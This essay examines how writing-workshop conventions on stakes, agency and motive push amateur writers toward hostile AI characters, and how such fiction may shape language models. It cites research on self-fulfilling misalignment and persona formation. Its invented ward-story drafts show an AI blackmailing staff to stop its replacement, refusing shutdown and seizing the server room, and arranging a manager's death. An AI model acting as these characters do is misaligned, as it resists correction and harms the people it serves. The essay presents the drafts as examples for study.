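# How writing conventions shape the AI characters of amateur fiction

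## Workshop advice, amateur fiction and the models trained on it

A craft convention is writing advice that a community treats as a standard for a good story. Three familiar conventions are to raise the stakes, give characters agency, and hold something back for the end. The stakes are what a character stands to lose if events go badly. Characters have agency when they can change the plot through choices that follow from their own wants. What the writer holds back is often a twist, a late disclosure that makes the reader reinterpret what came before. A twist usually needs planting, which means placing a detail early so that the later event seems prepared.

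Although this advice is not about artificial intelligence, it may encourage writers to create AI characters that endanger people, want something for themselves and hide the fact. Language models are trained on huge collections of text, and some researchers suspect that they learn from it how an AI is expected to behave. If the advice does have this effect on fiction and the researchers are right, the habits of amateur writing groups influence how real AI systems act, though perhaps only slightly. No known study has tested this whole chain of influence, and the evidence for its parts is very uneven.

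### How a workshop enforces its advice

A workshop is a group whose members read and criticise one another's drafts, in person or online. *Turkey City Lexicon*, Shiner and Sterling's glossary of story faults for science fiction groups, describes the usual procedure, which writers in the genre call the Milford system. Everyone brings a short manuscript, with copies for all. The members read and annotate the stories, then sit in a circle. The person to the writer's right speaks first, and the others follow in order with little cross-talk. The writer must keep silent until the last reader has finished, and may then reply. Afterwards the writer takes the marked copies home and revises.

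Nobody in the circle can order a change, but a writer who hears that ten people had trouble with the same page will probably revise it. Critters, an online workshop, tells newcomers that most pieces receive 15 to 20 critiques, that critiques usually contain more concerns than praise, and that writers will most want to address the concerns several readers share.

In *The Ghost of Workshops Past*, a history of the workshop method, the novelist S. L. Huang (2022) collects complaints about the method's effects on writers. The teacher Matthew Salesses found it so easy to write what the workshop wanted that he almost lost his own voice. He also observed that "the reader" whom members invoke tends to resemble the members. Huang's subject is the harm to writers of colour in mostly white American groups, and she doesn't discuss plots about machines. Still, the same pressure could act on any taste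 that a group shares, including a taste in villains.

### From Milford to the web

Huang traces the silent-author circle to the University of Iowa in the 1930s. It passed from there through the Bread Loaf writers' conference to Milford, Pennsylvania, where Damon Knight, Judith Merril and James Blish founded a science fiction conference in 1956. Milford admitted only published writers, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Milford Science Fiction Writers' Conference*. Beginners got the method in 1968, when Robin Scott Wilson started the Clarion workshop with help from Knight and Kate Wilhelm. None of the three knew much about teaching writing, so they adapted Milford's method. Clarion still runs for six weeks each summer, and reports that over a third of its graduates have gone on to publish. Wilhelm put its lessons into a book, *Storyteller*, for those who could not attend. A reviewer for Strange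 Horizons expected many aspiring professionals to want it.

The *Turkey City Lexicon* could spread more easily because it was free. It is named after a workshop in Austin, Texas, whose regulars helped Lewis Shiner compile the first version in 1988. They left it uncopyrighted and passed around photocopies. The magazine *Eidolon* printed it in spring 1990, according to the listing in Author Wars' *The Turkey City Lexicon*. Bruce Sterling, a Clarion graduate, rewrote it that September for the British magazine *Interzone* and again for a handbook by science fiction professionals. By then, as Sterling (1996) notes in *A Workshop Lexicon*, it had circulated for seven years in fan magazines, professional magazines and computer networks.

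Critters began in the same years. In *So, you want your SF/F/H critiqued, eh?*, a call for members on internet newsgroups, Andrew Burt (1995) complained that earlier online groups had failed because everybody submitted stories and hardly anybody critiqued them. He set a quota, and members who fell behind on critiques could not have their own work read. Twenty years later, Colorado Public Radio's *The Critter Captain and the 15,000 scifi writers* put the total at nearly 400,000 critiques. Critters also posted a copy of the Lexicon for members to use when critiquing, and members added their own entries.

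Some workshops have since moved away from the old critique circle. Huang found in 2022 that Clarion and another workshop, Viable Paradise, still used it, while Odyssey had replaced its format entirely and Clarion West, Clarion's sister workshop in Seattle, let students choose among several ways of giving critique. Clarion West now describes its methods as centred on students' goals. Fan fiction writers exchange feedback more loosely. Those interviewed for *Feedback Exchange and Online Affinity* (2022) sought serious criticism from trusted "beta readers" before posting a story, then received mostly brief encouragement from strangers. Writing videos also reach people who never join a group, and these viewers get advice but have no one to read their drafts.

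### What the Lexicon makes easy to say

Shiner compiled the list because having a term for a common problem "makes it easier to recognize and discuss". Most of the terms name faults. "Fuzz" is a motive that the author was too lazy to supply, and the word "somehow" is a sign of it. An "idiot plot" works only because the characters behave as suits the author. If an amateur brings in a story where a ship's computer somehow decides to kill the crew, one member can say "fuzz" and everybody knows what is wrong. The obvious repair is to give the computer a reason, but it still kills the crew.

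Sterling's fuller edition does include terms that apply to machines. "Submyth", a term credited to Ursula K. Le Guin, covers stock characters that fall short of archetype, such as the "crazed supercomputer". The entry on miraculous solutions, "God in the Box", lists artificial intelligence among the easy sources of miracles. "AM/FM" is an engineers' joke that contrasts clunky real machines with fantasies about technology. A group that knew these terms could attack a murderous computer as stale, or as far too competent. It could also easily apply the label "Motherhood Statement" to a story whose dangerous AI turns out to be manageable. That term describes a story that raises a profound threat to the human condition and then retreats to comfortable pieties, and the entry passes on the novelist Greg Egan's advice to burn the statement.

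The terms a workshop group had for criticizing AI characters depended on which edition of the lexicon it used. Critters posted an earlier edition, Shiner's *The Turkey City Lexicon*, which lacks "Submyth", "AM/FM" and "Motherhood Statement" and does not mention AI in its entry on miracles. Members working from it had terms for a missing motive, a second-hand setting, and badly handled surprises and planted objects, but none for the mad computer as a type. Neither edition has a term for the assumption that a machine with wants of its own will turn on people. If the author gives the machine a convincing motive for turning, a critic using either edition's terms can object only that the idea is stale.

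Members can object without a term, so the Lexicon is evidence of what was quick to say in a workshop, not of what people said. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a large study of taste, suggests that lists of criteria leave things out. It compared predictions of human verdicts on texts based on criteria that someone could put into words with predictions from a model trained directly on the texts and verdicts. In creative writing, humour and peer review, the stated criteria captured only 61 to 85 per cent of the preference. When the researchers put more weight on stated criteria, their models also lost more of the unstated part. A group that revises by checklist may run the same risk, although the study tested computer models, not workshop members.

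### Amateur fiction

Amateur fiction means stories, including fan fiction, that people post online or publish themselves without a professional editor. On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, users write stories in response to one another's prompts and vote on the results. *LitBench* (2025) reports that the forum has 18.9 million subscribers and more than a million stories. For *Reviews Matter* (2018), Frens, Davis and colleagues collected nearly 7 million stories from Fanfiction.net, about 61.5 billion words. Of the users who gave an age, 62 per cent were between 13 and 19. Neither count shows how many of the stories include an AI.

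Most scholarship on AI characters concerns published books and films. Editors and studios chose and reshaped those works, so findings about them apply to a teenager's forum story only by inference. The works also complicate the case against workshops, because an amateur may have taken a rebellious computer from a film without any influence from a critique group.

### How a language model comes by its characters

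Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a language model's training, in which the model learns to predict the text in a huge collection. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what each character wants and knows, which takes more than grammar. Developers often finish pretraining with midtraining, which uses a smaller, more selective dataset.

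At this point, a model only continues documents. Post-training turns it into an assistant with particular behaviour. Developers give it dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust its parameters so that the Assistant's replies are closer to what they prefer, for instance by being more helpful and accurate. The dialogues can cover only some of the situations in which people will later use the model.

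A persona is the character a model enacts when it answers, such as "an AI assistant". Marks and colleagues propose that a model learns many possible characters in pretraining, including real people, fictional people and fictional AIs, and that post-training selects and refines one. In one test, they began the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with half a sentence about a secret goal that it must not reveal, and the model gave the goal as making paperclips. That is a common goal for AIs in accounts of AI takeover, and they find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged it. They infer that the model drew on AI characters from its pretraining text. This seems right, but the prompt set up a villain, so the example shows that the model can produce such a character, not how often it does so without such a prompt. The character also may not have come from fiction, since the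 paperclip-maker began as a philosopher's thought experiment.

### The chain of claims

The later part of the hypothesis is already a small research field. Shallow Review's *Hyperstition studies*, an entry in a survey of AI safety work, describes a loop: people write stories about AI, the stories become training data, and the data shape how AI systems behave. ("Hyperstition" is a name for an idea that helps to make itself true.) Adding the workshops gives a chain of five claims:

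1. Workshop advice changes drafts.
2. The changed drafts fill websites.
3. The websites fill training data.
4. Training data forms a model's expectations of AI.
5. Those expectations affect the model's behaviour.

The measured effects of advice on drafts are small, and none of them concerns what an AI character does. Frens and colleagues found that writers on Fanfiction.net used a slightly more varied vocabulary as they accumulated reviews. About 650 reviews were associated with the same gain as one year of growing older, and reviews explained almost none of the variation between chapters. The finding is a correlation and does not address plot.

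Richard Jean So and Andrew Piper came closer to testing workshops themselves by comparing 100 novels by writers with an MFA, a graduate writing degree in which workshops are central, with 100 by writers without one. They used a computer to compare diction, style, theme, setting and characters, as Day (2016) reports in *My critique of a critique of MFA programs*. They found little difference, at least in vocabulary, according to Electric Literature's *MFA vs. CPU*, a hostile response. The response also points out that the comparison group consisted of novels reviewed in the *New York Times*. All 200 books had therefore passed through publishers, and writers without the degree may have attended workshops anyway. The result counts slightly against the view that workshops strongly affect how people write, but the study did not include amateurs.

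The claim that websites are full of stories changed by critique is supported mainly by argument. In interviews, fan writers describe revising with beta readers before they post, but the interviews cannot show what share of posted stories were critiqued, or whether the critique addressed the plot.

There is better reason to think that the stories reach training data. *LitBench* kept stories from before 2023 out of its test set, partly because they were more likely to be in the pretraining data of the models under study. This is an informed guess, made without inspecting the data. Deliberate use is easier to document. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) drew on a research collection of 300,000 r/WritingPrompts stories to train models that critique fiction.

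Workshop material can also reach a model without passing through a story website. *Agents' Room* (2024) used a dataset from writing workshops set up for the purpose, where writers drafted, received peer feedback, revised, and then submitted their work to a workshop lead for approval. The dataset is too small to train a model from scratch. *Cut the CARP* (2021) used a collection of story critiques, in which the critical comments were more informative than the positive ones. A model trained on such material could learn the conventions as rules, regardless of what the stories contain.

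Experiments have tested the claims about expectations and behaviour, mostly together. The hypothesis, called self-fulfilling misalignment, is that text describing misbehaving AIs makes models trained on it misbehave. Misalignment here means behaviour that goes against what an AI's developers and users intend, such as deceiving them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models that differed only in their AI-related text, and found that the text changed how often the models chose misaligned actions. The documents they added were machine-written and ranged from research papers to film plot summaries, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of fiction, let alone amateur fiction. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, write that their model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction. They inferred this and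 did not test it, but they did find that new stories about well-behaved AIs improved the model.

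## Conflict and rising stakes: how a helpful AI becomes the threat

Writers who are told that a story needs conflict are usually also told that the danger should grow as the story goes on. For an author who follows both pieces of advice in a story about a useful AI, the easiest revision may be to make the AI dangerous.

### The rule in the manuals

In *Story*, the screenwriting teacher Robert McKee writes that "nothing moves forward in a story except through conflict." He compares conflict to sound in music and says that when conflict stops, the audience becomes aware of time passing. In his model, the protagonist begins with a small effort, which fails and provokes opposition. A harder effort provokes stronger opposition. The story must not go back to smaller actions, and it ends with an action so extreme that the audience cannot imagine another beyond it. McKee also holds that a protagonist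 can be only as interesting as the forces opposing them, so the writer should make those forces strong enough to leave the protagonist an underdog.

Novelists often get their advice on stakes from *Writing the Breakout Novel* (2001) by Donald Maass, a New York literary agent. Maass thinks one principle will make any story more powerful: "Raise the stakes" (quoted in Annesi, 2016, *Raising the Right Stakes*). In *The 3 Key Types of “Stakes” that Drive Novels*, he separates personal stakes, the reasons a goal matters so much to the hero, from public stakes, which come from outside and often affect other people too. A writer raises the public stakes by making things worse and "promising even bigger disasters". Maass says this is easy in science fiction, where the action usually matters to people beyond the characters involved.

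Kurt Vonnegut's version is blunter: "Be a sadist." He tells authors to make awful things happen to their leading characters, however sweet and innocent, so that readers see what the characters are made of. The rule comes from the introduction to one of his story collections. Science fiction students can find it in *Kurt Vonnegut's Rules for Writers*, on the website of the Ad Astra Institute, which runs workshops in the genre.

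Amateurs pass such advice on to each other. *Raising the Stakes on Your Character* (2010) is a post by a blogger who had been rereading Maass and discussing stakes with a critique group. A contributor to Daily Kos, an American political site that also carries posts on writing, first came across this sense of the word in Maass's workbook and told other writers to raise the stakes. An essayist in The Common Reader complains that every American book about writing insists on conflict, and quotes a warning that readers will lose interest unless the antagonism increases. A few posts cannot show how often amateurs pass the advice on.

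### A ward, a rota and a Friday

Take an invented premise. An AI runs the rota on a hospital ward, deciding which nurse works which shift, and the hospital will replace it on Friday. An amateur brings a story about it to a workshop. The draft ends like this:

> On Monday the rota AI moved Bridget off nights because her son had exams. On Wednesday two nurses rang in sick, and it had found cover by breakfast. The new system was coming on Friday. On Thursday evening the AI wrote a list for its successor: who shouldn't work with whom, who needs the late bus, who will say yes when she ought to say no. Bridget read the list over her tea and added a name.

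The AI does its job, so nothing goes wrong. One critic likes the list but writes in the margin, "What happens if it fails? I never felt that anything was at risk. Can you raise the stakes?"

At home the author works through the questions that Maass, in *Exercise*, sets for novelists. What is the central problem? What would make it worse? What would make it even worse than that? Under what circumstances would the protagonist fail to solve it? The problem here is Friday. It would be worse if the changeover left a night shift empty, and worse still if the AI had emptied the shift on purpose. Bridget would surely fail if every hospital in the country used the same AI. The new ending reads:

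> On Thursday evening Bridget saw that nobody was down to work Friday night. She put in six names. The rota AI took them out. "Cancel my replacement," it wrote, "and you can have your nurses." She rang the next ward and then the hospital across the river. Both had the same message on their screens. Four hundred hospitals used that system, and it was already eleven o'clock.

The critic asked for something to be at risk, so the author put a whole country's patients in danger. Nobody in the workshop suggested a villain, but the author needed a source of trouble, and the AI was the easiest one to use.

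The AI is easy to use as the threat because it is already in the scene. A snowstorm needs some weather earlier in the story, and a corrupt manager needs a name and probably a conversation. A short story has little room for those sentences, especially if its author follows Vonnegut's rules that every sentence must reveal character or advance the action and that the story should start as close to the end as possible. The AI needs no such setup because it already decides who comes to work, and the replacement supplies a possible grievance.

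An AI threat is also easy to make bigger. A bitter nurse could wreck one ward's rota but would need accomplices to do the same in four hundred hospitals. Software can run in all of them at once, and most readers will accept this without explanation, so a writer can get from one empty shift to a national emergency in two sentences.

A less obvious pressure comes from the AI being good at its job. In the first draft, two nurses fall ill and the AI finds cover by breakfast. It will solve any other ordinary problem the author adds just as easily. To keep the conflict going, the author has to find a problem too big for the AI, take the AI away, or make the AI the problem. McKee's advice favours the last option. If a protagonist is only as interesting as the opposition, a very capable AI makes a much better opponent than ally.

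McKee also wants the opposition to get worse in kind. For each value in a story, he draws a scale that runs past the value's opposite to what he calls the negation of the negation. One of his scales for love runs from love through indifference and hatred to hatred that pretends to be love. His scale for freedom ends in slavery that people mistake for freedom. A writer who applied these scales to an AI that looks after nurses would probably end with an AI that harms the nurses and conceals it, so that they believe it is still looking after them.

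### Why good futures are hard to plot

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, described the same difficulty from the author's side in *Serious Stories* (2009). He begins by complaining that nobody would want to live in any of the utopias people have invented, and looks for part of the reason in writing manuals. He quotes two novelists who taught writing: Orson Scott Card, who held that stories are about people's pain, and Jack Bickham, who wanted every scene to end in disaster. As a child, Yudkowsky wrote stories in which things went well for his characters, but he stopped because of Card's rule.

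For some years he also assumed that no author could write about a superhuman AI that turned out well. He imagined such an AI as a safe genie that granted wishes, so anyone with a problem would wish it away and there would be no story. The rota AI that finds cover by breakfast removes the conflict in the same way, on a much smaller scale. He later came to think the lack of stories might have been a warning about the genie, since a world nobody wants to read about may be one where nobody wants to live.

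He concludes that "the best story and the best life will be produced by different criteria". He suspects this is because of how people are made. Pain is easier to produce than equally intense pleasure, and events on a page have to be larger than life to have any effect, so happiness may be too mild to affect readers. But he also thinks the manuals have a point. Stories in which everything goes right and the villain gives up, apologises and makes friends affect him like a fingernail on a blackboard. An amateur who rescued the second ward draft by having the AI apologise would risk that reaction.

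In the essay, Yudkowsky argues from his own taste as a reader. He asks whether any truly great story is not a tragedy, but he chose the list of stories himself, and it includes no comedies like Jane Austen's. He also suggests that a story may need only "striving", not disaster or pain, and remarks that somebody might test this. In *31 Laws of Fun*, from the same series, he adds that godlike beings spoil a human's standing as the main character, so an author should keep them well away from the human's playing field. An AI that can only arrange shifts already partly meets this requirement.

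Readers may expect disaster even before a critic asks for it. In an informal poll, a writer on a discussion forum described a half-finished novel to three Discord groups and asked what would happen next. In the novel, people called the Thinkers predict that somebody will build a hyper-intelligent machine that lacks human morality and destroys humanity. They decide to build one with human goals before that happens, but do not yet know how. The most common answer was that the Thinkers would overlook something and cause the catastrophe themselves.

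One respondent's revised plot is more informative than the tally. The respondent first said that the Thinkers would eventually succeed. After the poller reminded the group that the question was about the plot of a book, not real life, the respondent wrote, "Oh so we need to prolong conflict?" and added a greedy corporation with a rival AI, some theft and sabotage, and an ending in which both sides fail. Another respondent wanted the machines to run away together but expected them to bring humanity down.

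But the poll is weak evidence. The published chats quote only eight people, whom the poller picked as representative, and some of them were the poller's friends. People in a group could read one another's answers. The poller also expected failure, and told one group that its members did not seem to foresee a happy ending. The premise itself encourages people to predict failure, since it describes a proud group that cannot yet carry out its plan. A commenter suggested disguising real events that involved just as much pride, to see whether people would predict disaster there too. Without such a comparison, the answers could reflect expectations about proud people as much as about AI. The respondents were also guessing at a plot rather than writing one.

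### Trouble from somewhere else

If the need for conflict were enough to make an AI hostile, the ward story would have no good version with a loyal AI in it. But the author could have answered the critic like this:

> Snow closed the bridge at six. "I can staff one ward tonight, yours or the children's," the rota AI told Bridget. "I've rung everybody, and I've rung back the ones who said no." At midnight the new system would take over, and it had no information about the bridge. Bridget asked how many of the children were on oxygen.

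Patients may die in this version, and the situation is getting worse. Replacing the AI at midnight is now a danger too, because the ward will lose its best help. The AI is honest and does what it can, and the opposition comes from the weather, illness, whoever scheduled the changeover for midnight, and a choice with no good answer.

The manuals don't rule this out. McKee defines antagonism as everything that opposes the character's will, including the character's own doubts, and says explicitly that it need not be a villain. He says an arch-villain suits certain genres, and gives the Terminator, the killer robot of the films, as an example. He also discusses the helper who is too powerful, using the first *Superman* film. The villain launches two nuclear rockets in opposite directions, and Superman has to choose between them because he cannot be in two places at once. The rota AI with only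 enough nurses for one ward faces the same kind of choice.

McKee would probably also dislike the blackmail version. He complains about writers who obey the textbooks' demand for conflict and produce "phony, overwrought excuses for mayhem", and says that life is not about master criminals who hold cities to ransom. He admires the complexity of a scene in *Kramer vs. Kramer* in which a father whose wife has just left tries to make French toast for his son and ruins it. The boy's trust, the father's confidence and the pair's ability to manage on their own are all at stake.

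Maass likewise uses a family drama to show how public stakes grow. A nurse becomes nanny to a diabetic child and falls in love with the father. Then the mother, a drug user who had left, comes home hoping to win back her family and makes a dangerous mistake with some candy. The nurse eventually leaves. Everybody has more and more to lose, though nobody sets out to destroy anything. The ward's author could also use personal stakes. Bridget might have promised her son that this would be her last winter working nights, a promise she can keep only as long as the AI is there.

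The snow has drawbacks, because it takes more preparation than the blackmail and leaves the big decision to Bridget, while the AI gives her the facts and waits. An author who keeps an AI helpful by moving the trouble elsewhere may therefore make it less memorable, because the most exciting pages are about something else. If many authors did this, readers could still remember the murderous AIs even if fiction contained plenty of reliable ones. This is a guess about what readers remember, and counting stories would not settle it.

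### The case against compulsory conflict

Some writers reject the rule that a story needs conflict, and in their view the first draft may not have needed fixing. Ursula K. Le Guin argued this for decades. *The Carrier Bag Theory of Fiction* contrasts the story of the mammoth hunter, which has a spear and a hero, with the less gripping work of gathering wild oats, which fed people better. Le Guin proposes that a novel can be a bag that holds things in relation to one another. Conflict may be one of those relations, but she writes that "the reduction of narrative to conflict is absurd".

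In "The Carrier Bag Theory of Fiction", Ursula K. Le Guin argues, with science fiction particularly in mind, that when writers treat technology as a heroic conquest, their stories end in triumph or apocalypse. Fictional AIs often follow the same pattern, either saving everybody or killing them. Le Guin's alternative is a story that works like a bag, holding things together, and it would have room for a rota that keeps thirty people's lives in some kind of order.

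Le Guin makes the argument in a form that workshops can use in her writing manual, *Steering the Craft*. She defines a story as events that move through time and involve change, and a plot as a kind of story that uses action, usually conflict, and builds to a climax. She calls conflict one kind of behaviour among others that matter as much in any life, such as finding, losing, bearing and parting. Amateurs have shared the passage much as they have shared Maass's rule. The Fifth World's *Story Beyond Conflict* (2009) quotes it from a forum thread, and Daily Kos' *Write On! A Discussion of Story* (2023) presents it to a weekly writing group. When Naimon (2017) asked her about it in *A Conversation on Craft with Ursula K. Le Guin*, she objected to teachers who always want to know where the conflict is. She wanted writers to stop treating conflict as a story's "only lifeblood", not to leave it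 out.

Other writers keep the word "conflict" but define it more broadly. In *Reimagining Conflict*, an article for an association of science fiction writers, Brennan (2022) recalls learning a list of types, such as character against character, against nature, and against self. Some teachers add character against technology. Each type names an opponent. Brennan suggests that conflict is whatever instability sets a story in motion. A person who walks through a garden to find out where the path goes has an unmet wish but no enemy, and a slowly healing wound can also be the basis of a story. By that definition, the first ward draft already has conflict, because something is ending on Friday and the AI's knowledge of the nurses could be lost.

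Matthew Salesses has a different worry, that a writer can't add conflict without also taking a moral position. In *Some Attempts at (Re)Definition* (Pleiades, 2018), he accepts that conflict is what stands in the way of desire, but gives the example of a rich white man who hears an ice cream truck while driving through a Black neighbourhood. The man gets a flat tyre, changes it himself and gets his ice cream. The story has conflict, but it also presents trouble as bad luck that willpower overcomes, and leaves out everything that made the neighbourhood what it is. On this view, the ward story's writer made a moral choice by picking the AI as the culprit. The blackmail version leaves no room to ask why one empty shift is a crisis, or who decided to replace a system that worked.

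Salesses, quoted by Language Hat, also reminds writers that some traditions do not favour conflict. The usual example is a form found in China, Korea and Japan, called *kishōtenketsu* in Japanese. Its four parts are introduction, development, twist and conclusion. Oh's *Kishōtenketsu and its potential applications to prose writing* explains that developing events and revelations drive such a story, whereas the Western model relies on rising and falling tension. The twist need not expose anybody. *The Four Acts of Kishōtenketsu* (2026), a podcast episode for writers, describes it as sometimes less a surprise than a new way of seeing the story.

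The ward draft would need only a small change to fit. The AI arranges the week, and then the sick calls and exams come. In the third part, Bridget is in her kitchen and finds a notebook her mother kept when she ran the same ward. It contains the same sort of list, noting who needs the late bus and who can't say no. In the last part, Bridget adds her name to the AI's list. The reader now sees the AI, which has threatened no one, as the latest in a line of people who looked after that ward.

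The form can include conflict. The film *Parasite*, one of the podcast's examples, ends in several killings. Western audiences may be harder to win over, however. Nelson Literary Agency's *Kishotenketsu and Non Western Story Structures* (2022) quotes the writing adviser Kate Krake, who sees a risk in offering such stories to readers and viewers used to a central conflict that somebody defeats. Krake follows the usual advice herself and gives it to others. An essayist in The Millions reports that workshop friends very often remark on the lack of conflict in her stories, which reminds her of this East Asian convention. This is only one writer's experience, but it is a direct report of a workshop expecting conflict in stories that may have been following a different convention.

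### Forced or only easy

How much the convention constrains an author depends on whose version a workshop uses. Brennan's requires only that something be missing or out of balance, while McKee's requires growing opposition. But even McKee's version lets the author choose where the opposition comes from, so a story can meet his requirement with a loyal AI, as the snowed-in ward does.

The blackmailing AI is an easy choice, especially in a short story. A thousand-word story with one nurse and one computer has few other sources of conflict. On a spaceship with a single passenger, the computer may be the only thing that can oppose the passenger. A novel has room for storms, managers and the passenger's family. If this is right, hostile AIs should be more common in very short stories than in long ones by the same writers. Feedback about stakes should also lead writers to make more AIs hostile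 than feedback about, say, description. Comparing drafts from before and after a critique would test this.

The pressure also changes with the choice of main character. In all these versions, the reader worries about Bridget and her patients. If the author wants readers to worry about the AI, it needs something to lose, and the obvious choice is its place on the ward.

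## Character agency: why fictional AIs disobey and take revenge

An AI that could lose its place on the ward has a reason to act, and writing workshops favor characters who act. In *Just What the Humping Heck Is Character Agency, Anyway*, the novelist Wendig (2014) says characters should shape the plot more than it shapes them. Agency is the power to change events by one's own choices, and Wendig says characters without it "feel like props". *Agency* (2015), by a blogger on a fan fiction site, breaks the idea into steps: the character wants something for a reason, meets an obstacle, does something about it, and lives with the result.

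One reader commented under Wendig's post that he had realised a few minutes earlier that his main character lacked agency, and had found the post when he looked the problem up. He loved it but still didn't know what to do.

### An AI that only obeys

The rule that characters need agency is awkward for an AI built to serve. Writers Helping Writers (2023), a site for authors, asks why a character is in the story at all if nothing she does changes the outcome. The rota AI in the first ward draft does a lot, but only what the hospital bought it to do. One reader, commenting on an article about agency, gives "I'm just following orders" as the purest example of lacking it. The person who says this works hard at something but denies having any choice, which also describes an obedient machine.

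A fictional AI that wants what its owner wants behaves just like a tool with no wishes. Readers can tell the difference only when the AI is given an order it dislikes, and the quickest way for the author to show that it has a will of its own is to have it refuse. The owner will then presumably try to correct the AI or switch it off, which makes them opponents.

Suppose a critic writes on the ward story, "Lovely list, but does the AI want anything? It feels like a prop." The author revises:

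> On Thursday Mr Osei told the rota AI to copy its files to the new system and log off at midnight. "No," it wrote. He typed the order again. The server room down the corridor locked itself. Every screen on the ward showed Friday's rota, then Saturday's, then the whole of March.

The critic only asked what the AI wanted. The AI is clearly more than a prop, but it has also locked the hospital out of the hospital's own server room.

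An AI character may look like a villain simply because it takes the initiative. *Recent observations on the art of writing fiction*, a discussion among amateur writers, quotes the maxim "Villains act, heroes react." Wendig warns that an antagonist's scheme can leave every other character merely responding to it. If the AI makes the first move while readers are still worrying about another character, it is already in the antagonist's position in the plot, whatever its intentions.

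Other definitions of agency are less strict. According to The Mythcreant Podcast, a character who only reacts to a monster still has agency if the reaction can affect what happens. A reader's comment under *Agency in Fiction*, a blog post for writers, defines agency as the ability to make meaningful choices. Choosing between left and right in a tunnel is not meaningful if the character knows nothing about either branch. By these definitions, the rota AI could show agency in deciding which of two tired nurses to ring.

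The novelist Anders (2023), in *Don't Say Characters Lack "Agency."*, would rather drop the word "agency," which she associates with rugged individualism. Passive characters bother her much less than stories that don't take their protagonist's view of events seriously. Several commenters reply that she has the definition wrong, and that a character who has her own reasons for choosing not to act also has agency. On either view, an author whose AI character is criticized for lacking agency could respond by showing what the AI thinks of its orders before it carries them out. Some developers do the same in stories they write to train models.

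The AI can also want something that its orders don't cover:

> The new system had no box for notes. The rota AI asked Mr Osei for one, and he said it wasn't in the contract. So it asked him for an hour of Bridget's time, found somebody to do her drugs round, and told her to bring a pen.

This AI wants its successor to know about the late bus. When it meets an obstacle, it tries another way, and it changes the outcome, since Bridget now has the list. It also asks permission at each step. The scene is quieter than the one in the locked server room, and a critic who wanted a clash of wills might not count it as agency.

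### Injury and revenge

An AI can refuse an order without wanting to hurt anyone, so refusal explains disobedience but not revenge. Revenge comes more from the advice that characters, including antagonists, need motives a reader can understand. In *Mailbag*, the game writer Short (2021) answers a question about how to stop minor characters from being placeholders for the plot. Short says the author must know what each character wants or fears, and how they are trying to get what they want. The *Turkey City Lexicon* uses the term "fuzz" to criticize missing motivation. Readers of the locked server room story will probably ask why the AI acts as it does.

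Most ordinary motives don't suit a rota program, which has no rent to pay and nobody at home. An injury does. Readers know what it is to be overworked or blamed or thrown away, and all of these can happen to software that belongs to an employer. So the author adds a past:

> In its second winter, the rota AI warned Mr Osei eleven times that night shifts were short-staffed. A patient died on a night with two nurses on duty. Mr Osei deleted the warnings and told the inquiry that the software had made a mistake. In March he came in himself with chest pains. He rang the bell at four. The rota AI had put two nurses on his corridor and sent them both on their break.

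This improves the plot. The revenge matches the injury down to the number of nurses, and some readers will side with the AI. The injury also makes a peaceful ending harder to write, because the story seems unfinished if the AI takes the blame for a death and then cheerfully goes on finding cover.

In Lightspeed's *Six A.I. Types Who Annoy Us to Death*, the novelist Genevieve Valentine writes that villainous AIs tend to abandon their programming and become openly, often personally, antagonistic. Her examples include HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which murders an astronaut who questioned it. She finds some comfort in this, because a machine that people can anger is fallible, and people understand anger. Mother, the computer in *Alien*, frightens her more because it reports without any feeling that the crew is expendable.

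Mother, the ship's computer in *Alien*, is dangerous because it obeys the company's order. A writer can therefore make an AI deadly without giving it a will of its own. A workshop that insisted on knowing what Mother wants might well turn it into a character with its own motives, like HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

Stories of artificial beings that refuse orders and take revenge are much older than the workshops. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", a factory sells artificial workers all over the world. Helena, a visitor who pities them, persuades one of the scientists to make some of them more like people. One of the altered robots, Radius, stops working and declares that he wants no master. Meanwhile, governments have armed robots as soldiers. The robots revolt and kill everybody except Alquist, a builder they spare because he works with his hands,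 as they do.

Čapek finished the play more than thirty years before the first Milford conference, so workshop advice can't have created the pattern and at most gives authors a reason to keep using it. Čapek's robots also rebel as a class of workers, while the ward's AI has a quarrel with one manager. An author who follows the advice to make motives personal may keep the killing but leave out the political conflict behind it.

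The political version still appears in professional short fiction. Walton observes in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* that stories about subordination are often also about revolt. In Annalee Newitz's "The Blue Fairy's Manifesto", a robot visits automated workplaces to recruit the machines to a rebellion, with little success. In Hugh Howey's "Machine Learning", robots building a lift into space move towards an uprising that Howey portrays as righteous. Walton objects that the harm AI does, such as through surveillance or biased decisions, looks nothing like a human rebellion, and that comparing the two hides who suffers most.

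Another of Walton's examples is Fiona Moore's "The Little Friend", in which medical AIs have gone wrong. The AIs are suffering from a loss that any reader can understand, and people respond by giving them space to mourn the patients who died.

### Clever characters who plan

Rational fiction is a genre, much of it fan fiction, in which characters solve problems by thinking. *Rational Fic*, an entry in the fan culture encyclopedia Fanlore, traces the genre to Yudkowsky. In a 2009 post, *Rationalist Fiction*, he complained that nobody can imitate Sherlock Holmes, who finds the right clues as if by magic. The following year he began a fan novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, and others applied the approach to *Twilight* and Superman. The genre's Reddit forum asks for characters with clear goals and motives, a world with consistent rules, and a climax that depends on an intelligent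 solution.

At the end of 2014, katydee announced on the forum LessWrong that Yudkowsky had finished a series of posts on writing intelligent characters (*Yudkowsky's Abridged Guide to Intelligent Characters*). A blogger restates the rules in *On rationalist fiction* (2015). Even characters of ordinary intelligence should act in their own interest unless they have abiding reasons not to. The author should go through the reasoning behind a main character's important decisions, and the blogger would do the same for antagonists. Not every writer needs the rules. Wildbow, who writes long web serials, reportedly said, "I dunno, I just do what feels natural."

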